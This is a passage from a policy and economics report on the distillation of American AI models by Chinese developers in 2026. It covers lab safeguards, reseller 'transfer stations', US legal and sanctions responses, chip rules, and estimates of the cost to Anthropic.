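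Honest developers do face a burden, though Anthropic has tried to reduce it. The accompanying developer guide, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, lists ordinary practices that now cause errors, such as updating the time in the opening instructions with every request, deleting old reminders, adding tools partway through a task, or shortening the early part of a long conversation while keeping later reasoning. Anthropic offers a replacement for most of these. Developers who drop the affected reasoning instead may pay for significantly more output tokens. Those who stop editing old messages can save money by reusing cached text more often. People who use Claude's own apps or Claude Code don't have to change anything.

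Services that switch between models have less choice. If a router moves a conversation to a model that can't read the earlier reasoning, the API always drops that reasoning, even when the customer switched only to save money.

The main evidence that the new protections work is Anthropic's own early estimate that they cut harvested data by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI also relies on its own tests for the similar protection in GPT-6.2. In a campaign the size of Alibaba's, a cut of that size would leave between 1.5 and 15 million exchanges. The s1 project improved a model's mathematics with 1,000 examples, and Anthropic writes that distillation in its own research brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A distiller could therefore still teach a model a narrow skill with what remained, though covering many skills at once would be harder. The protections may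 also become less effective as distillers look for new techniques.

### Answers that are harder to learn from

In February, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards within its models that would make their outputs less useful for distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". It gave no measurements of either effect.

It is hard to make answers worse only for distillers, because what makes an answer good for a customer usually makes it good for training a student model too. For example, a program that runs for the customer will also pass a distiller's tests. A lab has more freedom to alter reasoning that the customer doesn't need to read, but a developer may still be able to repair the damage with reinforcement learning. The title of Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues' paper states that defences against distillation "easily break" after such training. This is plausible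 because a student that learns from its own successes no longer depends on flawed examples.

Zhipu's decision to give up on Claude Fable is some evidence that safeguards can deter distillers. But Zhipu was working on hacking exercises, so the safeguards that deterred it may have been those against cyberattacks rather than distillation. Zhipu also switched to another American lab's model, which shifted part of the problem to a competitor.

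The simplest way to keep a model's answers from distillers is to keep the model off general sale. By September, Anthropic had seen distillation attempts against models on general sale, but none against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public couldn't use. Some attempts may have gone unnoticed, but a small group of vetted customers is much easier to monitor than the public. Restricting access also prevents everyone else from using the model and loses the lab the revenue they would have brought in.

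### Sharing information between companies

If Zhipu can move from Claude to another lab's model, Anthropic and that lab have a reason to share information. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities. It also told other labs about the dating apps, whose operators used different companies' models for different tasks, and worked with those labs to disrupt the operation.

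According to CNAS, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build advanced AI, has begun helping its members share information. The forum published a brief on adversarial distillation on 23 February, the day Anthropic accused the three Chinese labs. By April, Chinese commentators had noticed the cooperation. The article in which Wang Xiang criticised Chinese companies' "shortcuts" was about what its title called a "Three Giants' Alliance" against distillation.

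xAI was not a member of the forum when CNAS published its report in June. CNAS wants the forum to admit xAI and to let routing services such as OpenRouter take part in this work. OpenRouter would have a reason to cooperate, because its business depends on access to American models. Antitrust and privacy law make companies cautious about sharing more.

CNAS proposes a shared database of hashes, modelled on one that internet companies use to remove terrorist material. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of text. Two labs could compare hashes of suspicious prompts without revealing the prompts, and a match would suggest that the same campaign had reached both labs.

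With an ordinary hash, changing one word produces a completely different code. Distillers send thousands of variations on a prompt, so the labs would need a hash that gives similar codes to similar texts. This would catch more campaigns, but it would also match more innocent customers, such as two banks that had copied the same prompt from a public guide. If the labs banned accounts for a match alone, a customer could lose access to Claude, GPT and Gemini at once because of one mistaken report.

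## What law and governments can do, and have done

A lab can close a reseller's accounts, but only a government can prosecute the people behind them or cut their companies off from American goods and banks. Since April 2026 the US government has accused Chinese developers of distillation, in increasing detail, but it doesn't appear to have punished any of them. The obstacles are partly diplomatic and partly legal. Congress wrote most of the relevant laws for goods, payments and break-ins, and a model's answers don't fit neatly into any of these categories.

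### Suing over the answers themselves

A claim for breach of contract may not work against a developer who bought logs from a stranger. Copyright can be enforced against anyone, but American law grants it only to human authors, so text that a model wrote on its own probably has no copyright owner. The labs' terms also generally assign any rights in an answer to the customer who asked for it.

Hidden reasoning may have better protection as a trade secret, meaning valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A lab could cite its encryption as one of those steps, but it couldn't make the same argument about answers it sends to millions of customers.

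### Fraud and hacking laws

CNAS considers some of the resale trade likely to be criminal under American law. Someone who uses fraudulent credentials to access a model may commit wire fraud, which means using electronic communications to obtain money or property by deception. They may also violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what the owner authorised. CNAS adds that selling such credentials may be a crime in many countries, and that payments for them could count as money laundering.

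These laws fit some sellers much better than others. A seller who uses an API key stolen from a company has plainly entered without permission. The case is weaker against someone who pays $200 for a subscription and shares it among five customers, because that seller has a valid password. Van Buren v. United States (2021) would also help that seller's defence, because the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to access don't break the hacking law merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose.

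In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 for reselling stolen credentials. The facts favoured Microsoft, since the credentials were stolen and the group's customers used the access to make deepfake images of people without their consent. According to CNAS, the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

Microsoft announced in February 2025 that a court order had let it seize a website central to the operation. It said members of the group had begun to blame one another, and that it was preparing to refer the case to American and foreign police. Losing the website disrupted the business, but an American civil court has little power over a defendant who stays in Iran. CNAS cites the case to illustrate how limited enforcement is.

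Most transfer stations would be harder to sue than Storm-2139, which used stolen keys and whose customers were producing images that few governments would defend. A station in Beijing that shares paid subscriptions among programmers has no obvious local victim, so the local police have little reason to help an American company. They could still close the station for breaking China's registration rules.

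### Export lists and emergency sanctions

The Commerce Department can add a company to its Entity List without a trial. Anyone who wants to send that company controlled American goods then needs a licence. CNAS wants the department to list transfer stations and foreign routing services that carry distillation traffic, and to refuse most licence applications for them.

The Commerce Department doesn't treat cloud computing or answers sent over an API as controlled items. American companies would have to screen for listed resellers and might prefer to avoid them, but a lab that answered a listed reseller's requests might not break any export rule.

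Two of the companies Anthropic accuses were already on the US Entity List for other reasons. The Commerce Department added SenseTime in 2019 over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, and Zhipu in January 2025 over its alleged help to the Chinese military. Anthropic still detected traffic from Zhipu in the summer of 2026. A ban on serving Zhipu wouldn't have stopped this traffic by itself, because Anthropic first had to work out which accounts were Zhipu's.

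The president has a broader power under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets him restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. CNAS proposes an order with two levels of penalty. The milder one would forbid American companies to supply AI services to a named company. The harsher one would freeze that company's American assets and bar Americans from dealing with it or its subsidiaries. CNAS would start with the harsher penalty for resellers and the milder one for Chinese developers, then extend the harsher one to the developers if they continued.

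CNAS is inconsistent about what such an order could achieve. It first describes the order as overcoming the Entity List's limits, but later says that without a new law, the Remote Access Security Act, neither measure could fully stop American companies from answering a designated company's requests.

Another problem, described in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, is that IEEPA doesn't allow controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers may qualify. But the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, so there is a precedent for restricting online services.

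### The April memorandum and H.R. 8283

The White House memorandum of 23 April, NSTM-4, committed the administration to telling American AI companies what it knew about distillation campaigns, helping them coordinate, working with them on best practices, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Only the last could penalise a distiller, and Uren mocked it as a promise to explore measures without taking them. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

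The labs have trouble coordinating because they are competitors. Just Security cites an April press report that they shared little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. Narrow exchanges, such as sharing the signatures of a fraudulent account network, would probably survive a legal challenge, but cautious lawyers would want to review each one. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission removed a similar doubt about sharing information on cyberattacks, and Congress passed legal protections for it a year later. Those protections don't clearly cover sharing information about distillers, who use ordinary commercial accounts instead of malware.

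The Stored Communications Act also complicates sharing between companies. It restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers' messages and records, with an exception for protecting the provider's own "rights or property". If Anthropic warned OpenAI about an account, it would arguably be protecting OpenAI's property rather than its own. CNAS considers it unsettled how the law applies to sharing across the industry, and wants the government to confirm that companies may exchange network addresses, account indicators and hashed prompts, though not the prompts themselves.

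The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would go further than the memorandum. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify foreign entities that had extracted capabilities from American models, along with the suppliers of fraudulent accounts. The government would publish a list of attackers, and officials from several agencies would vote on whether to add them to the Entity List. The president could also choose to freeze their assets. In spring the bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate, and according to Just Security, Congress might add it to the annual defence bill.

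Just Security defends the president's discretion because he could offer to hold back if a company stopped distilling, but discretion also makes it easy for him to do nothing. The reporting requirement may prove more useful. Just Security accepts that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular Chinese lab, and expects the government's assessments to address this.

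Industry groups worry about the burden on cloud companies, which would have to screen customers for links to listed labs. Full sanctions could also hurt American companies that use Chinese models. In mid-2026 Chinese models handled roughly 61 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. If the Treasury froze Alibaba's assets, an American start-up that had built its product on Qwen would need to know whether it could keep using the model.

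### The order that switched off Fable

In June the Commerce Department tried a much blunter control. It sent Anthropic a private letter that required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly check every customer's nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Source |
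|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce sends the letter, days after the models' release, and Anthropic withdraws them | Harvard Law Review |
| 23 June | A legal technology company challenges the order in court | Harvard Law Review |
| 26 June | A second letter exempts "certain trusted partners" | National Law Review |
| 30 June | Anthropic announces that the government has lifted the controls | Uren |
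| 1 July | Fable returns with additional safeguards | National Law Review |

Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, reports that concern about a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, apparently prompted the order, so it doesn't seem to have been about distillation. But it shows what happens when a control can't distinguish between customers. A hospital in Toronto lost Fable on the same day as a transfer station in Beijing. At that month's G7 summit, President Macron of France warned that if Washington could switch off access overnight, American AI companies would suffer too.

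Uren thinks such controls probably would have prevented distillation, but only by keeping everyone from using the models. They might not have prevented it even then, because the order covered only two models. Anthropic says Moonshot's traffic between May and July went mostly to Opus, which wasn't one of them. If Anthropic had kept serving Americans, resellers could also have used accounts that Americans had opened.

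The order also raised the question of whether access to a model is an export. Under American rules, a company can "export" technology by releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States. According to the Harvard Law Review, answering a prompt probably doesn't count as a release. The customer never sees the model's parameters or source code, and the department has said that potential access to technology isn't enough.

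Commerce could reply that a customer can extract a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review answers that engineers can also reconstruct source code from an ordinary finished program, though laboriously, and the rules on release to foreign nationals still exclude finished programs. This reading seems better, but Commerce lifted the order a week after the lawsuit began, so the question probably remains open. If Commerce were right, it could also argue that the Entity List already covers access to models, and CNAS would have less need for a new law.

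### From sanctions threats to the chip rule

Reuters reported in mid-June that more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were due to be added to the Entity List. Uren writes that the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. On 21 July, after the release of Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property and raised the possibility of sanctions, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026).

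On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a security advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models. The advisory carried no penalties. It said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than that Beijing had ordered it. The agencies advised labs to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. TNW's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that any customer the lab wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing why. This is a serious objection because a classifier can flag many innocent customers, and they would not know to appeal, as they could if they lost their accounts.

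The Commerce Department's rule on data centres, which took effect on 19 November, was the first of these measures to impose a lasting restriction, but it applies to chips. A data centre needs a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA reports that, under guidance Commerce released on 1 December, some operators that already serve such companies must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

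A transfer station only forwards requests, so it needs no advanced chips. The limit also leaves plenty of computing power for training on collected answers, as a rough calculation shows:

- **The work:** training takes about six calculations per token for each parameter in use, by a common rule of thumb. DeepSeek's R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and Epoch AI put its fine-tuning set at 6.4 billion tokens. One pass through the set therefore takes about 1.4 × 10²¹ calculations.
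- **The speed:** suppose each H100 manages 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Together, 750 of them manage 3 × 10¹⁷.
- **The time:** one pass takes about 4,700 seconds, or 80 minutes.

A real project would take longer, because developers make several passes and run many experiments, but a lab could still do this kind of fine-tuning without exceeding the limit. The rule restricts pre-training and large-scale reinforcement learning much more, because they need far more computing power.

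On 23 November, Commerce added Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions and six other companies to the Entity List. It cited a risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, according to *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Commerce didn't specify any violation by Apex, and Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips. This is the closest the government has come to listing an accused developer since the campaigns became public, but distillation wasn't the stated reason. The government doesn't appear to have listed or sanctioned any reseller for selling access to models.

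### Resellers or developers

CNAS recommends targeting resellers because they depend on servers, sales platforms and payment services concentrated in a few places. It wants American officials to ask the governments of those places for legal help and to warn banks about payments to transfer stations. Feldman and his co-authors also believe the US government has the tools to act against resellers. Singapore might well cooperate, but Hong Kong, the other main hub, is less likely to help the United States against companies that serve mainland China.

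Uren expects the market to adapt to anything short of an outright ban because it has so many kinds of paying customer. The earlier example supports this view. A station that charges $14.29 for tokens officially priced at $100 has $11.43 to spend on them. If enforcement doubled the cost of those tokens, the station could double its price to $28.58 and still undercut the official price by more than 70 percent. Some students would stop buying, but a well-funded developer could easily pay.

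Developers have more to lose than resellers. Alibaba, for example, has shares traded in New York and does business in the United States, as Anthropic pointed out to lawmakers. Uren thinks action against particular companies is a more promising deterrent, but doubts the administration will risk its relations with Beijing. The plan to list DeepSeek failed for that reason. Just Security nevertheless recommends first putting the responsible labs on the Entity List, then considering sanctions on them and their suppliers.

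The Atlantic Council warns that lists of companies and countries quickly go out of date. Spyware makers got round export controls by setting up subsidiaries in other countries, and the Council sees AI companies doing the same. It cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which export law allows. The Council proposes that governments require AI resellers to disclose their owners and track individuals who move between companies. It also suggests expanding a Commerce Department rule that extends restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but the department has suspended that rule until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

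The November chip rule avoids part of this problem because it applies to any company with a parent in the restricted countries, without having to name each one. That approach suits data centres, which are large and hard to hide. It would be less effective against transfer stations, where an operator can buy accounts in other people's names.

*The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) argues that stricter chip controls may encourage distillation. Chinese companies that can't buy foreign chips become more dependent on domestic ones, which local governments subsidise. One development zone in Beijing refunds 40 percent of computing costs on Chinese chips and 30 percent on others. Sun thinks this dependence pushes companies to pursue the state's goals by every available route, including distillation. Sun also thinks that distillation then leads to calls for stricter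 controls.

The argument may hold without the subsidies, since a company short of chips already has a good reason to let Claude do some of the work on American servers. Sun also accepts that enforcement has slowed some transfers of technology, and that the cycle would end if Chinese chips became too weak to train competitive models.

### The charge of a double standard

China's Ministry of Commerce is right that developers in both countries distil models, but that doesn't address the charge that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts. TNW reported that Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

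Some Americans' objections are harder to dismiss, because US labs are defending themselves against claims that they copied other people's work. On 1 September the Justice Department filed a brief in OpenAI's copyright dispute with the New York Times and other publishers, arguing that training on copyrighted text is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. About a week later, the security agencies condemned Chinese companies for training on American models' answers. Klaassen (2026) argues in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* that the US government can't consistently hold both positions.

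The labs can reply that they object both to how Chinese developers obtained the answers and to what they did with them. American courts already separate these questions. In the case that led to Anthropic's settlement with authors, the judge ruled in 2025 that training on books was fair use but that building a library from pirated copies was not. By the same reasoning, a Chinese developer might be free to train on Claude's answers but still have broken the law by using stolen accounts to collect them.

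This reply is much weaker against a developer who downloaded a public dataset. The lab could then complain only that its terms forbid training a rival, but many publishers' terms also forbid AI companies from collecting their articles. A lab that trained on those articles anyway would struggle to explain why its own terms should bind a developer who never agreed to them.

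## What the trade costs frontier labs, and what it gives their rivals

Resale and distillation can cost a lab money through lost sales, computing it isn't paid for, lower prices and a shorter technical lead. Rough estimates suggest that the distillers' own use of Claude is worth very little compared with Anthropic's revenue. Lower prices and a shorter lead could cost far more, but only if training on the lab's outputs made rivals' models much better.

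### Sales that labs refuse and resellers make

A transfer station takes a sale from Anthropic only if Anthropic would have served the customer. Anthropic won't serve a programmer in Shanghai, so it loses no sale when a station does. The executive's estimate that the 2025 ownership rule would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" is therefore an estimate of the cost of Anthropic's policy, not of the resale trade.

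That cost was substantial for the company at the time. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. CNA doesn't specify the period the executive had in mind, but if "low hundreds of millions" means $100 million to $300 million a year, the rule put 2 to 7 percent of that revenue at risk. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and the same share of that would be roughly $350 million to $1.1 billion. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the barred companies would have moved to Chinese models anyway.

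Some of this money still reaches the labs. When a station pays legitimately for subscriptions or API credit, Anthropic earns revenue from customers it would have turned away, so the trade can add to a lab's sales.

Resellers take sales from labs by undercutting their prices in countries where the labs sell. The English-language services that Wu and colleagues audited could easily have done this. Nobody has counted the customers lost this way, and the list price of the tokens they use would overstate the loss. Someone who pays $14.29 for $100 worth of tokens might have bought only $30 worth at full price, in which case the lab has lost $30 in sales.

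### Computing that nobody paid for

The largest wholesaler identified by the House Committee may handle over $365 million of API usage a year at list price. Labs spend less than list price to serve this usage. If they spent 40 cents per dollar of list price (an invented figure) and nobody paid for any of the usage, the wholesaler would cost them about $146 million a year, and ten wholesalers of that size would cost them almost $1.5 billion.

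The true figure is probably lower because many sellers pay something. On the same assumption, a shared $200 subscription that yields $1,750 of list-price use costs the lab $700 to serve, a loss of $500. A subscriber who uses $300 worth costs $120 to serve, which leaves the lab $80. The lab therefore loses money on resold subscriptions mainly when sellers use the accounts very heavily, as the cheapest sellers have to.

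The lab does not always bear the cost of fraud, since a company whose API key is stolen may get the bill instead. When the lab does bear the cost and its servers are already full, it also loses the sales it could have made with the same capacity, so the list price measures the damage better than the cost of serving does.

### The Alibaba campaign at list price

The list-price value of Alibaba's campaign depends on the length of the exchanges, the share of tokens that Claude generated, and the price of each type of token.

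Lambert, writing in Interconnects, considered a range of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for the February campaigns. Opus 4.6 and 4.7, from which Alibaba collected reasoning, cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The middle estimate below assumes 17,500 tokens per exchange, a fifth of them output, which gives an average price of $9 per million tokens.

| | June letter | September disclosure |
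|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 28.8 million | 151 million |
| Tokens | 288 to 720 billion | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |
| Lowest value (short exchanges, all tokens at $5) | $1.4 million | $7.6 million |
| Middle value | $4.5 million | $24 million |
| Highest value (long exchanges, all tokens at $25) | $18 million | $94 million |
| Middle value as a share of first-half revenue | 0.03% | 0.15% |

Even the highest value in the table is less than 0.6 percent of what Anthropic earned in the first half of the year. This slightly overstates the share, because the September count runs to the end of July. The true value was probably nearer the bottom of the range, because cached text costs much less. Alibaba's suppliers also presumably paid for some of the accounts.

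In October, Anthropic said that its new safeguards had turned away "trillions of tokens". At the same list prices, a trillion tokens would sell for $5 million to $25 million. If Anthropic turned away five trillion, it gave up at most $125 million, which is less than a day's sales at the third quarter's pace.

A distiller who bought through a transfer station would have paid even less. At Qian's usual rate of 1 yuan per dollar, the middle estimate of $24 million falls to about $3.4 million. This supports the claim in *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, that distillers see the expected cost as trivial compared with the value of what they extract. But a low price shows only that the answers were worth at least a few million dollars to Alibaba, not whether they were worth billions.

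### The officials' estimate of billions

US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American labs billions of dollars, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Music Business Worldwide. The article doesn't explain how they reached the estimate or whether it covers lost sales, lost profit or the research costs that rivals avoided.

They can't have meant the price of the answers. At the highest value in the table, an exchange is worth about 63 cents, so it would take 1.6 billion exchanges to reach $1 billion, more than eight times the total that Anthropic attributed to five companies in September. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* summarises the scale described in the security agencies' own advisory as "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges". Ten billion tokens would cost between $50,000 and $250,000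 at the Opus prices above.

Lost revenue could plausibly reach billions of dollars a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that pace. If competition from distilled models forced the company to charge 3 percent less for everything, and customers didn't buy more, it would lose about $2 billion a year. The officials' figure is believable, but it depends on distillation having lowered prices, and the officials haven't published evidence that it did.

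In its letter about Alibaba, Anthropic also claims that distillation turns "hundreds of billions of dollars" of American investment into a subsidy for rivals. That figure makes sense only for the American industry as a whole. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its accounts. The $9.4 billion difference, plus its revenue since the start of 2025, suggests that it had spent a little over $30 billion. Much of the industry's investment also went into data centres, which a rival can't copy by collecting a model's answers.

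A rival's savings also differ from the lab's losses. If Alibaba saves $500 million on research by using Claude's answers, Anthropic doesn't lose $500 million, because it would have done its own research anyway. Anthropic loses money when a customer chooses Qwen instead of Claude, or when it cuts its prices to prevent that.

### Cheaper rivals and falling prices

The price of using AI to process the same amount of text at the same level of performance fell 97 percent, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents, according to Morningstar figures in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 percent in September 2026, but Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro still costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

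In April, open models handled 13 percent of the text that passed through Vercel, a platform that routes requests between models. By August they handled more than half. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent on the platform. If that spending figure also refers to August, customers were paying on average at least about twice as much per token for Claude as for open models. Many evidently send easy work to a cheap model and pay for Claude where quality matters.

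Distillation does not explain the whole shift. OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80% in July, which probably put at least as much pressure on Anthropic as anything Moonshot did. Better chips and more efficient models also lower prices. A Chinese company can undercut Claude by accepting a smaller profit, whether or not it has trained on Claude's answers.

Anthropic's recent slowdown also has explanations that don't involve foreign competition. Its revenue grew by 145 percent from the first quarter to the second, but by only 45 percent from the second to the third. Mowshowitz thinks the company struggled against OpenAI, whose Astra model impressed people while several versions of Opus disappointed them. He also mentions customers' concerns about data retention in Fable and a claimed seasonal dip in demand, but he doesn't blame Chinese competitors.

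Even so, a modest effect on prices would matter to a company with Anthropic's costs. Its adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was about $1.85 billion, a margin of 11 percent. If its prices had been 5 percent lower and usage the same, revenue would have been $840 million lower and that profit would have fallen by almost half. Anthropic has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, and it must pay most of this no matter how well its models sell.

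Just Security argues that distillation erodes "the economic foundation" of American leadership in AI, since the labs need revenue to build the next model. The argument is sound within its limits, but growth has so far hidden any such erosion. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and $965 billion the following June. The company reported repeated distillation campaigns during that period and might have grown even faster without them. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks total spending on AI wouldn't shrink even after a 90 percent price cut if usage keeps growing at its current pace.

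### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares to the public in America must describe the risks to their business. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is the preliminary prospectus for its planned Nasdaq listing.

According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic says in its prospectus that third parties have tried to copy, distil or reverse-engineer its models, sometimes by permitted means. The company warns that this could make Claude less distinctive and let competitors launch products at lower cost. It also repeats its concern about copies that lack Claude's safety controls.

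Elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic warns that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow". That would hurt Anthropic more than Google or Meta, because "substantially all" of its revenue comes from AI. But the gap could narrow without distillation. Anthropic acknowledges that its own safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious competitors, and American rivals could catch up as easily as Chinese ones.

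These warnings are weaker evidence than they may seem. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves out a risk that later comes true, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of. Anthropic's list takes up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the finance professor Jay Ritter as saying that sprawling lists are common. The passages on distillation describe what could happen to Anthropic's business and don't establish that it has already lost customers.

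Anthropic's prospectus tells investors that the company could lose money if it fails to keep Chinese users out. It also warns, Zhou reports, that new American rules could shrink the company's market by stopping it from serving customers with links to China.

### What a lag can and can't reveal

Open models trail closed ones in performance by about four months on average, according to an Epoch AI estimate that TechCentral.ie cites. *How far behind are open models* found a similar gap on public benchmarks and one roughly twice as large on private benchmarks. Both estimates include open models from outside China.

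A short lag matters because labs earn most of their money from new models. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If an open model matches Claude four months after release, customers have a cheaper alternative for the last two of those six months. If it takes nine months, Anthropic will usually have replaced the model by then. However, a longer lead over Moonshot wouldn't let Anthropic charge more if OpenAI were selling something just as good.

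The labs also worry about what rivals could do with the time they gain. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in its letter about Alibaba that distillation would help Chinese companies match the cyberattack capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview sooner. A lead of a few months could give defenders time to fix software before attackers have a comparable model, so shortening it could cause harm beyond the labs' own financial losses.

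But the length of a lag doesn't show what caused it. Followers buy data and tune their models for benchmarks, and they also know which approaches worked and can read published research.

Causes can also cancel out. Suppose chip controls add five months to a Chinese lab's lag, distillation removes three and the lab's own research removes two. An observer would see no change in the lag and might conclude that none of the three mattered. Anthropic argues along these lines that distillation hides the effect of chip controls. The argument is reasonable, but the lag would be the same if research had removed all five months and distillation none.

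### The delays of late 2026

A better way to measure what distillation contributes is to see what happens when it becomes harder. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made their models' hidden reasoning more difficult to collect. But the US government restricted Chinese companies' access to overseas computing at almost the same time, so the effect of the labs' changes is difficult to isolate.

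Reuters reported on 26 November that Chinese developers were having difficulties. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) includes Reuters' account of Zhipu and Moonshot, which came from people familiar with the companies. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) adds an internal estimate by DeepSeek researchers.

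| Developer | Reported effect | Cause given | Status in late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | GLM-5.5 misses its planned November release | Partly safeguards against distillation | Already happening |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.5 slips into the first quarter of 2027 or later | Limits on overseas computing | Forecast |
| Moonshot | The gap between major releases grows from six months to 12 or more | Complete loss of overseas computing | Forecast |
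| DeepSeek | Its lag behind the best American models grows from 3–6 months to 9 | Complete loss of distillation | Forecast |

Only Zhipu's delay had already happened, and its timing helps somewhat to separate the causes. The computing rule took effect on 19 November, so it can hardly explain why a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters wasn't ready for release that month, though Zhipu could have lost access earlier if data centres anticipated the rule. The company had still hoped to finish training and release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, so the safeguards and whatever else went wrong had delayed it by about a month or two. The computing rule could add up to three months, or more.

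This is thin evidence for the article's conclusion that the American labs' efforts have slowed Chinese AI development. One anonymous person said that safeguards were part of the reason for one delay, and Zhipu didn't immediately respond to Reuters. Very large models are often delayed, and staff at a company that missed a deadline may rather blame an American competitor than their own engineering.

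On 23 November, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a smaller model built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is true, the company made a large improvement through its own research while distillation was getting harder. But it may also have collected Claude's answers for GLM-5.4 long before the safeguards took effect.

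Kyle Chan, the Brookings researcher, told VOA that efforts against distillation will probably affect some labs sooner, through their intermediate releases, while limits on remote computing should matter more for flagship models. If so, the safeguards against distillation should have delayed GLM-5.4, and the computing rule should have delayed GLM-5.5. The reported pattern so far is nearly the opposite, but two releases from one company are far too few to reject Chan's account.

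Paul Triolo, of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, whereas Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its processors. This fits the reports on Moonshot, which recently cancelled a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia's Blackwell processors in Indonesia. The forecast of longer gaps between its releases also concerns only computing power. Moonshot may still have gained from Claude, but its insiders apparently see chips as the more urgent problem.

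The forecasts for Moonshot and DeepSeek also describe a complete loss of access, which neither company has yet suffered. Commerce will consider data centres' applications case by case. Anthropic estimates that distillers are left with 1 to 10 percent of what they used to collect.

Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. That will make the effect of distillation even harder to isolate, because a lab could fall behind through unreliable hardware just as it loses access to Claude. The most useful comparison would be between labs that have similar computing power but rely to different degrees on American models' answers. If the labs that distilled heavily slowed down more after the autumn changes, the loss of distillation would be a likely cause.

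Nobody is sure which labs those are. The newsletter Interconnect (not Lambert's Interconnects) argued that independent labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot distil because they are desperate for good data, while labs inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business. Anthropic later attributed its largest count of exchanges to Alibaba and also accused Xiaomi, which doesn't fit this argument neatly because both are large technology companies.

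### How much rivals would have achieved anyway

The DeepSeek estimate comes closest to showing how much distillation helps a rival, because the people who made it know how their models were trained. If DeepSeek would be nine months behind without distillation and is now three to six months behind, distillation has moved it forward by three to six months. However, the estimate was reported second-hand, and researchers can be wrong about how well they would manage without a tool they rely on.

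Taken at face value, the estimate supports both sides of the argument. A lab that could get within nine months of the frontier without distillation has done most of the work itself, but distillation would still have cut that gap by a third to two-thirds.

The American official who called distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap could therefore be right about the last few months, and Moonshot could also be right that its own research produced most of what its models can do.

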